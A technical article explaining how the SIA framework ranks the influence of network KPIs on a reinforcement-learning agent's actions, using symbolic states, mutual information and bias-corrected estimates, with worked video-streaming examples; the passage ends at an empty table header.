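# Mutual information between symbolic KPI states and agent actions as a global explanation of a reinforcement-learning policy

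## Policies, performance indicators and symbolic states

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers use it to run parts of mobile networks, where the controller repeatedly reads a few measurements, called key performance indicators (KPIs), and decides what to do next. The trained controller is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights which KPIs influence its actions. However, an engineer can use its logs to compute the mutual information between each KPI and the controller's actions. This measures how much knowing the KPI reduces uncertainty about the action, on average. *SIA* (Symbolic Interpretability for Anticipatory deep reinforcement learning; Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) is a software framework for explaining controllers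 that receive forecasts. It replaces each KPI reading with a short symbolic label, then calculates the mutual information between the labels and the actions.

### Choosing the next piece of a video

A streaming service cuts a video into chunks of about four seconds and stores each chunk at several bitrates. Before the player downloads each chunk, an algorithm picks its bitrate. In *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017) trained a neural network to make this choice, and SIA's video agent is adapted from that network.

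The *agent* observes a *state* before choosing each *action*. In Pensieve, the state holds the throughput and download time of the last eight chunks, the sizes of the next chunk at each bitrate, the seconds of video waiting in the playback buffer, the number of chunks left and the last bitrate chosen. The action is one of six bitrates between 300 and 4,300 kilobits per second. The *policy* is the rule, here the neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state, so two visits to the same state can end in different actions.

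Mao and colleagues define the *reward* for a whole video as the summed quality of its chunks, minus a penalty for every second the picture freezes and minus the size of every change in quality. In the simplest version, quality is the bitrate in megabits per second (Mbps) and each frozen second subtracts 4.3, so one second of stalling cancels the quality of a chunk at the top bitrate. Stepping up from 1.2 to 2.85 Mbps adds 2.85 for quality and subtracts 1.65 for the change, which leaves 1.2, the same as staying at 1.2 Mbps. The step raises the total only through later chunks. Training therefore aims to maximize cumulative reward, with future rewards slightly discounted. It compares the reward that followed an action with what the agent could expect from that state, and raises the probability of actions that did better.

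### What the agent can change and what it cannot

A bitrate choice changes the buffer in a way that simple arithmetic captures. Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022), in *CausalSim*, a work on simulating such systems, write the rule (leaving aside the case of a full buffer) as

next buffer = max(0, buffer − chunk size ÷ throughput) + chunk duration.

Suppose the buffer holds 8 seconds of video and the network delivers 2 Mbps. A 4-second chunk encoded at 2.85 Mbps contains 11.4 megabits and takes 5.7 seconds to arrive, which leaves 6.3 seconds in the buffer. At an encoding rate of 1.2 Mbps, the chunk takes 2.4 seconds to arrive and the buffer grows to 9.6 seconds. The buffer is a *controllable* KPI because the agent's action changes its next value, although network capacity also affects it. Network capacity is *exogenous* because it changes with congestion and the user's movements, regardless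 of what the agent does.

Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026) formalize the distinction in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* by splitting the state into two parts. The next value of the exogenous part depends only on its present value, while the next value of the controllable part depends on both parts and on the action. In their reservoir example, tomorrow's water level is today's level plus the inflow minus the water released. The operator chooses the release but has no influence on the rain.

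Some indicators are hard to classify as either exogenous or affected by the agent's actions. Measured throughput can depend on the agent's choice of bitrate, although it looks exogenous. On an emulated link with a fixed 6 Mbps, Mao and colleagues found that players fetching small low-bitrate chunks measured less throughput than players fetching large ones. This happened because the transport protocol starts slowly again after each pause, and the effect vanished when they switched that behaviour off. Alomar and colleagues studied logs from Puffer, a live streaming service that assigns bitrate algorithms to viewers at random, and found that the distribution of throughput differed between algorithms. It would not have differed if throughput depended only on the network. Even closely related work can classify the same indicators differently. Jabbari and colleagues list the transmitted bitrate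 and the queue of waiting data as exogenous for an agent that divides radio capacity among types of traffic. In *SYMBXRL*, the predecessor of SIA, Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues (2025) describe an agent with the same task and indicators as one whose actions affect all of them. "Exogenous" is therefore best read as a modelling assumption that an analyst can check.

The distinction matters because an agent can learn the consequences of its own actions but does not anticipate a sudden loss of capacity. If the throughput in the example above falls from 2 to 1 Mbps just as the download begins, the 2.85 Mbps chunk takes 11.4 seconds, the picture freezes for 3.4 of them, and the reward drops by more than 14. The 1.2 Mbps chunk would arrive in 4.8 seconds without a freeze, and an agent with advance information about the fall could choose it instead.

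Some designers therefore add forecasts of exogenous KPIs to the state. Jabbari and colleagues call the resulting agents *anticipatory*, and give their own agents forecasts for the next four steps. In *ProCAVE* (Chatri, Akbari and colleagues, 2026), a system for delivering video from servers near the user, the bitrate agent receives nine numbers, three of which are throughput forecasts for 4, 8 and 12 seconds ahead. However, *Video Streaming with Kairos* (2025) calls throughput prediction inherently ill-posed and reports that it often lowers the quality viewers get. An agent might also ignore its forecasts, since they are computed from past readings. If the agent already receives those readings, the forecasts add no new evidence but present the same evidence in a more convenient form, and the agent may learn to rely on either.

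### Explaining one decision or the whole policy

Whether the agent uses its forecasts is a question about its general behaviour. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) makes the usual distinction between *local* explanations, which account for the choice of one action, and *global* explanations, which describe the policy as a whole. A local explanation might say why the player dropped to 300 kilobits per second at a particular moment. Finding that the chosen bitrate is more closely associated with the buffer than with the throughput over thousands of chunks would be a global explanation.

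SIA explains single decisions with an Influence Score for each KPI, and the policy as a whole with mutual information and graphs that show which actions tend to follow which. All of these explanations are *post-hoc* in Saulières's terms, meaning that they are produced after training and don't change the policy.

Mutual information is an average over situations, so each situation counts in proportion to how often it occurs. A nearly empty buffer may fully determine the action, but if it occurs in only one decision out of a hundred, it adds little to the mutual information between the buffer's state and the action. An engineer worried about rare emergencies would also want local explanations.

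### From a reading to a symbol

SIA's symbolizer, the component that makes the labels, uses notation borrowed from first-order logic. Each label starts with a word for the direction of change, followed by the name of the KPI and its attributes in brackets. Jabbari and colleagues give the example of a throughput reading that rises from 12.3 to 15.7 Mbps.

The symbolizer first computes the change since the previous reading as a fraction of that reading. If the change exceeds a threshold, 5% by default, the label starts with *inc* or *dec*; otherwise it starts with *const*. Here the change is 3.4 ÷ 12.3, or 27.6%, so the label starts with *inc*. An operator can set a lower threshold for a steady KPI such as packet loss and a higher one for a signal that fluctuates more. With the default threshold, a KPI that climbs by 4% at every step gets *const* each time, even though ten such steps raise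 it by 48%. The published algorithm also does not specify what to do when the previous reading is zero, which would be an ordinary value for a queue of waiting data.

Next comes the level. The symbolizer ranks the reading among earlier readings of the same KPI and assigns it to one of five bands, from VeryLow to VeryHigh, each covering twenty percentiles. In the example the boundaries between the bands lie at 7.2, 10.5, 13.8 and 18.2 Mbps. The reading of 15.7 falls between the last two and gets the label High. (Jabbari and colleagues put it at the 72nd percentile; interpolating between their boundaries gives about the 69th, which is in the same band.)

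Finding percentiles normally means storing and sorting all past readings, which is awkward for a system that must keep up with a live network. SIA avoids this by using the P² algorithm, which Jain and Chlamtac presented in *The P² Algorithm for Dynamic Calculation of Quantiles and Histograms* (1985). The algorithm keeps only five markers for each percentile. To track the 20th percentile, it places them at the minimum, the estimated 10th, 20th and 60th percentiles, and the maximum. Each new reading raises the positions of the markers above it by one. When one of the three middle markers is at least one place from its correct position, the algorithm moves it one place towards that position and estimates its new value from a parabola through the marker and its two neighbours. Memory use stays constant as readings accumulate, and in Jain and Chlamtac's tests the estimates were almost as precise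 as those from full sorting.

However, "High" has no fixed meaning in megabits. P² estimates percentiles over everything observed so far, so the boundaries move as data come in, and the same reading can be High in the morning and Medium by the evening. The longer the history, the more slowly the boundaries respond to a lasting change in the network. Streaming estimators can also be badly wrong when conditions keep shifting. *Stream quantiles via maximal entropy histograms* (2014) reports that existing methods often gave grossly inaccurate results on three large, highly unstable data streams. Anyone comparing labels from distant parts of a log should first check how far the boundaries have moved.

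If a forecast is available, the symbolizer adds a trend. It fits a straight line to the forecast values and ranks the slope among past slopes. Slopes below the 40th percentile count as Dropping, those from the 40th to the 60th as Fluctuating, and those above as Spiking. In the example, the forecast is 14.9, 13.2, 11.8 and 9.7 Mbps. The fitted line falls by 1.70 Mbps per step (the paper prints 1.68). Jabbari and colleagues place that slope at the 23rd percentile, so the trend is Dropping. The complete symbol is inc(tput, High, Dropping), which means that throughput has just risen to a level that is high relative to its past values and is forecast to fall.

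The trend names are easy to misread. Because forecasts are ranked against earlier ones, a gently rising forecast counts as Dropping if most earlier forecasts rose more steeply. Fluctuating also doesn't mean that the forecast goes up and down. A forecast of 10, 14, 14 and 10 Mbps and a flat forecast of 12 Mbps both have a slope of zero, so they get the same trend.

Three directions, five levels and three trends make at most 45 symbols for one KPI, or 15 for a KPI without a forecast. SIA keeps these numbers small by recording each KPI separately. A joint record of four KPIs with forecasts would have 45⁴ possible combinations, about 4.1 million, most of which would never appear in a log. However, separate records miss any pattern that shows only when two KPIs are read together. Jabbari and colleagues also tried other numbers of bands. Fewer than three gave explanations too general to be useful,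 while more than seven lengthened the initial period in which the records are too sparse to rely on.

The policy takes the raw numbers as input, not these symbols. It may well choose different bitrates at 14 and 18 Mbps, although both readings are High in the example. Converting the readings to symbols removes the distinction between them before the mutual information is computed.

### Symbols for actions

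The symbolizer also converts actions into symbols, whose form depends on the agent. For ordered choices such as bitrates, the symbol can record the change from the previous action, so dec(bitrate, 1200, 750) means a decrease from 1,200 to 750 kilobits per second. For a choice among named options, such as a base station's rule for sharing its capacity, the symbol gives the name of the option, as in toPolicy(WF). Another of SIA's test agents decides which of seven users of a multi-antenna base station to serve, which allows 2⁷, or 128, actions. For this agent, the symbol gives only a group of users and the percentage of resources the group receives.

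The form of the action symbol affects the result of a statistical comparison. With six bitrates, a symbol that records both the old and the new bitrate can take 36 values. The old bitrate is also one of the agent's inputs, so the label for that input would share information with the action symbol even if the policy ignored the input. A symbol for the new bitrate alone avoids this problem.

Much of this scheme comes from SymbXRL, which already wrote each KPI as a direction of change and a level, and used P² to set the boundaries between levels. Its levels were quartiles and its symbols included no forecast, so it had 12 symbols per KPI, where SIA has up to 45. SymbXRL explained an agent by counting how often each symbol occurred, graphing the transitions between the agent's actions, and plotting *correlation density maps*, which show which decisions coincide with which effects on the KPIs.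 One map showed that an agent tuned for broadband traffic held its allocation of radio resources steady in the same high band 93% of the time and adapted mainly by changing its scheduling rule. A reader has to study such a map cell by cell. SIA added forecast trends and used mutual information to give each KPI a single number, so that an engineer can rank the KPIs.

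## Definition of the measure and what follows from it

A KPI can reduce uncertainty about the action only if the action is uncertain without it. If an agent picks 1,200 kilobits per second every time, an observer can predict its next action without looking at any KPI. The calculation therefore starts from the uncertainty of the actions. The standard measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, which Claude Shannon introduced in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). SIA's mutual information is a difference between two entropies.

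### Entropy

If p(a) is the share of decisions in which the agent takes action a, the entropy of its actions is

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a).

The sum runs over all actions, and an action that never occurs adds zero. Base-2 logarithms give the entropy in bits. An agent that divides its choices evenly between two bitrates has an entropy of 1 bit. If it used all six of Pensieve's bitrates equally often, the entropy would be log₂ 6, or 2.585 bits, which is the maximum for six actions. Using some bitrates more often than others lowers the entropy.

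A bit can be pictured as the answer to a yes-or-no question. Suppose an agent chooses one bitrate half the time, another a quarter of the time, and two others an eighth of the time each. The quickest way to find out which one it chose is to ask about each bitrate in turn, starting with the most common. This takes one question half the time, two questions a quarter of the time and three otherwise, which is 1.75 on average. The entropy is also 1.75 bits, an exact match because every probability is a power of 1/2. For other distributions, the best method averages at most one question more than the entropy.

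The *conditional entropy* H(A|Sₖ) is the average uncertainty about the agent's action A that remains once an observer knows Sₖ, the symbolic state of KPI k. It equals the entropy of the actions taken under each symbol, averaged across symbols, with each symbol weighted by its share of the decisions.

### Three forms of one quantity

Jabbari and colleagues define the mutual information between a KPI and the action as

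I(Sₖ; A) = Σ Σ p(s, a) log [ p(s, a) ÷ (p(s) p(a)) ],

where the sums run over the KPI's symbols s and the actions a. The product p(s) p(a) is the probability that the pair would have if symbol and action were independent. The formula thus measures how far the real joint distribution is from independence.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a player has three buffer levels and three bitrates, and its decisions fall in these proportions:

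| Buffer level | 300 kbps | 1,200 kbps | 2,850 kbps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| High | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 8 | 16 | 8 | 32 |

This calculation treats the proportions as exact probabilities, although in a real log of only 32 decisions they would have a large sampling error. A low buffer and 300 kbps occur together with probability 4/32, or 1/8. Under independence the probability would be 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16. The pair is twice as common as that, so it contributes 1/8 × log₂ 2 = 1/8 bit. A high buffer with 2,850 kbps contributes another 1/8 bit. The other five pairs that occur are exactly as common as under independence, so their logarithms are zero, and the two empty cells also add nothing. The contributions sum to a mutual information of 1/4 bit.

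The same number comes out as a drop in entropy. Since p(s, a) equals p(s) p(a|s), the fraction inside the logarithm simplifies to p(a|s) ÷ p(a). Writing the logarithm of this ratio as a difference gives

I(Sₖ; A) = H(A) − H(A|Sₖ).

In the example, H(A) is 1.5 bits. When the buffer is low or high, the agent chooses between two bitrates with equal probability, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. When the buffer is medium, the uncertainty stays at 1.5 bits. The weighted average is 1.25 bits, so knowing the buffer level reduces uncertainty about the action by 0.25 bits.

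Grouping the terms by symbol gives another form:

I(Sₖ; A) = Σ p(s) D( p(a|s) ‖ p(a) ).

Here D(p‖q) = Σ p log (p ÷ q) is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how much a distribution p differs from a reference distribution q. For the low buffer it is ½ log₂ (½ ÷ ¼) + ½ log₂ (½ ÷ ½), or half a bit. The high buffer also gives half a bit and the medium buffer zero, so the weighted average is again 0.25 bits. This form is useful because the separate terms show which symbols account for the total. In this example, all the information comes from the low and high buffers, and the agent's behaviour at a medium buffer matches its overall behaviour.

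The entropy form holds only as an average over symbols. Suppose the buffer is high half the time and low the other half. The agent always picks 1,200 kbps when the buffer is high, and picks 300 or 1,200 kbps with equal probability when it is low. Overall, it picks 1,200 kbps three quarters of the time, so the entropy of its actions is 0.811 bits. An observer who learns that the buffer is low becomes less certain of the action, because the entropy rises to 1 bit, while one who learns that it is high has no uncertainty left. The average entropy once the buffer state is known is 0.5 bits, so the mutual information is 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits.

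The published formula does not specify the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, 0.25 bits becomes 0.173 nats. The ranking of the KPIs is the same in either unit, but anyone comparing figures from two analyses has to know the unit of each.

### Zero, symmetry and the ceiling

Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only if the symbol and the action are independent. The proof rests on the fact that ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Write p for the probability of a pair and q for its probability under independence. Then

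−I = Σ p ln (q ÷ p) ≤ Σ p (q ÷ p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p ≤ 0,

with the sums over the pairs that occur. (The last step holds because the p's add up to 1 and the q's to at most 1.) For I to be zero, q must equal p for every pair, which is the definition of independence.

Mutual information is also symmetric, so a KPI carries exactly as much information about the action as the action carries about the KPI. This is a problem for Jabbari and colleagues' claim that the measure "pinpoints which metrics most strongly steer decisions", because steering implies a direction of influence that mutual information does not capture. Consider an agent that ignores its buffer but tends to repeat its last bitrate. A run of low bitrates fills the buffer, so a full buffer will often coincide with another low bitrate. The mutual information is positive, although the buffer has no influence on the choice.

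Renaming the symbols or the actions also leaves the mutual information unchanged, because it only reorders the terms in the sum. This makes the measure suitable for actions with no natural order, such as a base station's choice of scheduling rule. But the result does not depend on whether a relation makes sense. If one player requests the lowest bitrate when its buffer is nearly empty and the highest when it is full, and another does the reverse, their mutual information is the same as long as each buffer level occurs equally often for both, even though the second player would stall constantly. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, a review of ways to divide information among several sources, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) make the more general point that different mechanisms can produce distributions that are identical apart from their labels, and that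 no purely statistical measure can tell them apart. An engineer who finds a high value should therefore check the underlying table to see which symbols go with which actions.

Since conditional entropy cannot be negative, mutual information cannot exceed H(A), and it equals H(A) when the KPI's symbol fully determines the action. By symmetry, it cannot exceed the entropy of the symbol either. A KPI with 15 symbols has an entropy of at most 3.91 bits, and one with 45 symbols at most 5.49 bits. For an agent that used 128 different actions equally often, H(A) would be 7 bits, so no single KPI of these sizes could fully determine its actions.

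Dividing by H(A) turns the measure into a share between 0 and 1. The buffer in the table above accounts for 0.25 of 1.5 bits, or one sixth of the uncertainty. Dividing does not change the ranking of KPIs within one agent, since they all have the same denominator, but it matters when an engineer compares agents. In one of SIA's video tests, the agent without forecasts spent 43% of its time at 750 kbps, while the agent with bandwidth forecasts spent over 58% at 1,200 kbps. Entropy would be highest if each agent spread its remaining choices evenly over the other five bitrates, which gives upper limits of 2.31 bits without forecasts and 1.96 bits with them. A KPI could therefore have lower mutual information with the second agent's actions only because there was less uncertainty to remove.

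The normalised figure can also mislead. An agent that takes the same action 99% of the time has an entropy of only 0.081 bits. A KPI that perfectly predicts the remaining 1% gets a share of 100%, the same as a KPI that determines every choice of an agent with six equally common actions. Reporting H(A) alongside the share is safer.

### A relation that correlation misses

Simple correlation would not be enough because, as Liardi and colleagues point out, it detects linear relations, or at least ones that run roughly in one direction, while mutual information detects dependence of any shape.

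Suppose a base station can add extra error-correcting data to a transmission. The extra data is unnecessary when the signal is strong and does not help when it is very weak, so the agent adds it only at a medium signal level. Let the three levels be equally common and coded as 1, 2 and 3, and let the action be 1 when the agent adds the data and 0 otherwise. Correlation depends on the average product of the two variables' deviations from their means, which here equals the average of (level − 2) × action. The correlation is zero because the action is 0 at levels 1 and 3, and level − 2 is 0 at level 2.

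However, the signal level determines the action completely, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the action. The agent acts a third of the time, so this entropy is H(A) = ⅓ log₂ 3 + ⅔ log₂ 1.5 = 0.918 bits.

The correlation in this example is zero because low and high signals are equally common. If low signals were more common, the mean level would fall below 2 and the correlation would no longer be zero, though it would understate how closely the signal and the action are related. An engineer who suspected the pattern could also recode the signal as its distance from the middle level, which would make the correlation −1. Mutual information detects the pattern without anyone having to guess its shape first. However, it does not show whether the action rises or falls with the KPI, which the sign of the correlation does.

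### Discretization and lost information

Jabbari and colleagues say that their measure captures nonlinear relationships "without distributional assumptions or discretization". The claim about distributional assumptions is fair, because the formula does not require the readings to be normally distributed or the policy to be linear.

The claim about discretization is true only in a narrow sense. The formula needs no further binning because the symbolizer has already divided the readings into bands, so the analyst's choice of bands and thresholds still affects the result. Mutual information between a continuous reading and a discrete action is also well defined. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon treated continuous quantities by dividing their range into a large but finite number of small regions and letting the regions shrink, whereas SIA uses only five bands.

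Converting KPI data into symbols can lose information about the agent's actions but cannot add any. This follows from the *data-processing inequality*, which states that processing a variable cannot increase the information it carries about another variable. For example, if two symbols are merged into one, the actions taken under the merged symbol are a mixture of the actions taken under each. A mixture of two distributions has at least as much entropy as the two have on average, so merging raises H(A|Sₖ) unless the agent chooses actions with the same probabilities under both symbols. The inequality compares the symbol with everything used to compute it: the current and previous readings, the older readings that set the boundaries, and the forecast.

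Dividing a signal into bands can remove all the information it carries about the action. Suppose the signal in the base station example varies continuously, and the agent adds extra data whenever the reading lies in the middle third of its distribution. The raw reading then carries 0.918 bits about the action. The table shows how much of this remains after the readings are divided into equally common bands.

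| Number of bands | Share of decisions in bands where the action stays uncertain | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 0% | 0.918 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.459 |
| 5 | 40% | 0.551 |
| 7 | 29% | 0.656 |

With two bands, the agent acts a third of the time in each, so the bands carry no information about whether it acts. Three bands happen to match the policy's thresholds and lose no information. SIA's five bands lose 40% of the information because the thresholds fall inside Low and High, and SymbXRL's four bands lose half.

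More bands do not guarantee more information. Five bands give less than three here, which is consistent with the inequality because the five do not come from splitting the three. Fifteen bands would split both sets and recover the full 0.918 bits. On a finite log, though, extra symbols also raise the estimate by chance, so an engineer cannot simply choose the number of bands that gives the highest value.

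This affects both the individual values and the ranking of KPIs. If an agent depends equally on two KPIs, the one whose thresholds lie closer to the band boundaries will score higher. Percentile bands help with such comparisons because they put about a fifth of the readings in each level, whatever the KPI's units. The level part of every symbol therefore has an entropy of about 2.32 bits, and readings that cluster in a narrow range don't lower a KPI's maximum possible score. The exception is a KPI that often repeats one value, such as the length of a queue that is usually empty.

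### Policy complexity

The same formula applies to everything the policy observes at once. If S is the whole state and π(a|s) the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, then

I(S; A) = Σ p(s) Σ π(a|s) log [ π(a|s) ÷ p(a) ].

Cognitive scientists use this quantity to study how people limit their mental effort. *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia* calls it *policy complexity* and describes it as the average number of bits needed to encode the policy with arbitrarily small error. A person who responds the same way to everything has a policy complexity of zero. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* adds a capacity limit. Someone whose capacity is too small to encode the best action for every state has to use a policy that depends less on the state.

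Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a learning algorithm that subtracts a penalty for policy complexity from the reward. The penalty for a single state is the divergence of the policy there from the agent's overall action frequencies, the same kind of term as in the sum over symbols above. They trained agents to cross two small grids, one with holes in the ice and one beside a cliff, and varied the size of the penalty. Agents with more complex policies earned more reward. When Wu and Sims raised the penalty, the divergence fell to almost nothing in much of the grid but remained high near the holes and along the narrow path above the cliff, where a wrong step loses a lot of reward.

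SIA's measure for each KPI, I(Sₖ; A), is at most the policy complexity, I(S; A), which is at most the action entropy, H(A). The policy chooses its action from the state alone, so a symbol computed from past or present readings cannot carry more information about the action than the state does. The values for separate KPIs generally do not add up to I(S; A), because KPIs can duplicate one another or matter only in combination.

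For a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state, H(A|S) is zero and policy complexity equals H(A). Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, used this fact to measure how efficiently agents use information. They ran deterministic versions of four kinds of agent on eight simulated movement tasks and divided the reward by the entropy of the actions. An agent trained to prefer predictable sequences of actions earned the most reward per bit in five of the tasks. For deterministic agents, policy complexity measures only how varied the actions are. A separate figure for each KPI can show which inputs account for that variety.

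Pensieve's policy outputs action probabilities, and an agent that samples from them has some randomness that no KPI can explain. Suppose an agent chooses between two bitrates and looks only at whether its buffer is low or high, each of which occurs half the time. It picks the lower bitrate 90% of the time when the buffer is low and 10% of the time when it is high. H(A) is 1 bit, and 0.469 bits remain when the whole state is known, so the buffer level carries 0.531 bits about the action. This is 100% of the policy complexity, so there is nothing left for other KPIs to explain. Dividing by H(A) instead gives 53%, which could wrongly suggest that other KPIs account for the rest.

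An engineer with access to the network can estimate policy complexity without a table of all possible states. The network outputs π(a|s), so the engineer can average log π(a|s) − log p(a) over logged decisions, as Wu and Sims did. p(a) must be the true overall frequency of each action. With any other reference, the average also includes the divergence of the true frequencies from that reference, which makes it an upper bound on the mutual information, as Saanum and colleagues note. Wu and Sims took p(a) from a running average that favours recent actions, so their figures may be slightly too high.

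### The Influence Score

SIA's local explanation, the Influence Score, looks very similar to a term of the mutual information. At each decision, Jabbari and colleagues take the current symbol of each KPI and look up how often each action followed that symbol in the past. This gives one action distribution per KPI, Pₖ. They then average these distributions over all KPIs to obtain a baseline, B. The score of KPI k is

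ISₖ = D(Pₖ ‖ B) × δ.

The factor δ is an alignment weight. For ordered actions such as bitrates, it equals exp(−d²/(2σ²)), where d is the distance between the action the agent took and the most likely action given the KPI's symbol, and σ is a setting. The weight is 1 when the two actions are the same, 0.61 when d = σ and 0.14 when d = 2σ.

It would be natural to expect the local score to average out to the global measure over a long log. It does not, even without the alignment weight, because the baseline is different. Mutual information compares the action distribution for a symbol with the agent's overall action frequencies, while the Influence Score compares it with the distributions for the other KPIs' current symbols. Averaged over the KPIs at one decision, the unweighted score is

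(1 ÷ K) Σ D(Pₖ ‖ B) = H(B) − (1 ÷ K) Σ H(Pₖ),

where K is the number of KPIs. This is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a standard measure of how much several distributions disagree.

Suppose an agent chooses between 300 kbps and a higher bitrate, and chooses 300 kbps in 20% of all decisions. It has two KPIs, buffer and throughput.

| | Chance of 300 kbps given the buffer symbol | Chance of 300 kbps given the throughput symbol | Divergence from overall frequencies: buffer, throughput (bits) | Unweighted Influence Score: buffer, throughput (bits) |
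|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both KPIs informative | 90% | 90% | 1.65, 1.65 | 0, 0 |
| Only the buffer informative | 90% | 20% | 1.65, 0 | 0.42, 0.37 |

When both symbols strongly favour 300 kbps, the two distributions are identical to their average, so both KPIs score zero. When the throughput symbol doesn't change the action frequencies from their overall values, throughput still scores almost as high as the buffer because its distribution differs from the buffer's. If the agent then chooses 300 kbps, the alignment weight helps by lowering the score of throughput, whose most likely action is the higher bitrate. If the agent chooses the higher bitrate, the weight lowers the buffer's score instead, and a reduction of more than 12% ranks throughput first even though it is uninformative. If an agent has only one KPI, the baseline is that KPI's own distribution, so the score is always zero, even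 if the KPI determines every action.

Jabbari and colleagues write that the divergence from their baseline shows how much a KPI's state reduces uncertainty about the action. That describes mutual information, which is the average reduction, but not the Influence Score, which measures how distinctive a KPI's signal is among the KPIs. This can help spot the one KPI that points to a different action from the rest. To get a local score that agrees with the global measure, an engineer could replace the baseline B with the overall action frequencies and drop the alignment weight. The score's average over all the decisions in a log would then equal the mutual information computed from the same counts.

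## Estimating mutual information from logged decisions

The examples so far used exact probabilities. An engineer with a log has to estimate them from a limited number of decisions, which causes a systematic error. Even a KPI unrelated to the agent's actions gets a positive score, and that score tends to rise with the KPI's number of symbols.

### From a log to a count table

The engineer first pairs each symbol with the action that follows it. For the video agent, this means pairing each bitrate choice with the buffer symbol from the last reading before the download. The reading after the download already reflects the choice, since downloading a large chunk drains the buffer. Using that reading would measure how the agent affects its buffer, not how its choices depend on the buffer. This mistake is easy to make if the log puts an action and the resulting reading on the same line.

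Next, the engineer counts the pairs. Let n(s, a) be the number of decisions in which action a followed symbol s, n(s) and n(a) the totals for each symbol and each action, and N the number of decisions. The *plug-in estimate* puts observed frequencies in place of the true probabilities:

Î = Σ Σ (n(s, a) ÷ N) ln [ N n(s, a) ÷ (n(s) n(a)) ].

Natural logarithms give the estimate in nats and keep the error formulas simple. Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits. For a KPI with 45 symbols and an agent with six actions, the table has 270 cells. As the log grows, the frequencies approach the true probabilities and the estimate approaches the true mutual information.

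### Why the estimate is usually too high

Pethel and Hahs (2014), in *Exact Test of Independence Using Mutual Information*, simulated 75 rolls of two independent dice 10,000 times. The true mutual information is zero, but the most common estimate was about 0.3 bits, more than a tenth of the entropy of a roll. The counts in a finite sample almost never exactly match the proportions expected under independence. Any mismatch, in either direction, adds to the estimate, so the errors don't cancel.

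The size of the error follows from how sampling affects entropy estimates. An observed frequency varies around the true probability p with variance p(1 − p)/N. Because the function −p ln p curves downwards, with second derivative −1/p, this variation lowers its average by about (1 − p)/(2N). Over m possible outcomes, these reductions add up to an entropy estimate that is too low by about (m − 1)/(2N) nats.

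Mutual information can be written as H(S) + H(A) − H(S, A), where H(S, A) is the entropy of the pair. With r symbols, c actions and rc possible pairs, its error is therefore

−(r − 1)/2N − (c − 1)/2N + (rc − 1)/2N = (r − 1)(c − 1)/2N.

The estimate is too high because the pair has many more possible outcomes than the symbol or the action alone, so its entropy is underestimated the most. For a KPI that is independent of the action, the average score equals this error and is called the *chance level*. The table gives the chance level for six actions and 1,000 decisions. The standard deviation and the threshold assume that successive decisions are independent.

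| Symbols | Chance level (bits) | Standard deviation (bits) | Value exceeded by chance 5% of the time (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.023 |
| 15 | 0.050 | 0.009 | 0.065 |
| 45 | 0.159 | 0.015 | 0.184 |

A raw ranking thus favours KPIs with more symbols. In SIA, a KPI with a forecast has up to 45 symbols and a KPI without one has up to 15. After 1,000 decisions, a forecast KPI that the agent ignores would score about 0.11 bits higher than an ignored KPI without a forecast. An engineer could wrongly conclude that the agent relies on its forecasts. Jabbari and colleagues describe no correction for this effect.

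The formula is an approximation and becomes less accurate as the counts get smaller. For the dice, it gives 0.24 bits, compared with 0.3 bits in the simulation, because 75 rolls provide only about two for each of the 36 pairs.

It also assumes that every pair can occur. If a KPI fully determines the action, each symbol goes with only one action, so there are r possible pairs instead of rc. The error is then −(c − 1)/2N, so the estimate is slightly too low. In general, with K possible pairs, the error is (K − r − c + 1)/2N.

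### Correcting the estimate

The *Miller–Madow correction* subtracts the expected error from the plug-in estimate. The earlier table of three buffer levels and three bitrates gave 0.25 bits. If its entries were counts from a log of 32 decisions, the expected error would be 4/64 nats, or 0.09 bits, which leaves 0.16 bits. But two of the table's nine cells are empty. If the agent never makes those choices, only seven pairs are possible and the expected error is 0.045 bits, which leaves 0.205 bits. 32 decisions are too few to tell whether an empty cell is impossible or just rare. *Ranking by Dependence* (Steck, 2012) recommends reducing the correction when some combinations are missing.

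The full correction can make the estimate less accurate when a KPI strongly influences the agent. If a 45-symbol KPI determines every action, the plug-in estimate after 1,000 decisions is too low by less than 0.004 bits, and the full correction would subtract another 0.159 bits.

*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (Bâ, 2026) derives the error formulas for all three quantities and proves that the corrected and uncorrected estimates have the same limiting distribution. The correction subtracts a constant, so it does not make the estimate more variable. Bâ tested it on a simulated insurance portfolio with three age groups of drivers and four levels of claim, where the true mutual information was 0.0097 nats. With 100 drivers, the uncorrected (plug-in) estimate was about 0.03 nats too high, an error about three times the true value, while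 the corrected estimates were centred near the true value.

Bâ recommends the corrected version for up to 200 observations and considers either version suitable from 500. Those limits suit a table of 12 cells, where the error at 500 observations is 0.006 nats. An agent with six actions and a 45-symbol KPI would need more than 18,000 decisions to reach the same error.

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compares four other corrections. The study concerns neural networks that classify data, not agents, but its tables have a similar shape. These networks divide their inputs into many regions, and the study estimates how much information an input's region gives about its class. It sorts the results by *occupancy*, the number of regions that contain data divided by the number of samples. The figures below are average estimates in bits.

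| Occupancy | Plug-in | Miller–Madow | Grassberger | Chao–Shen | Chao–Wang–Jost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
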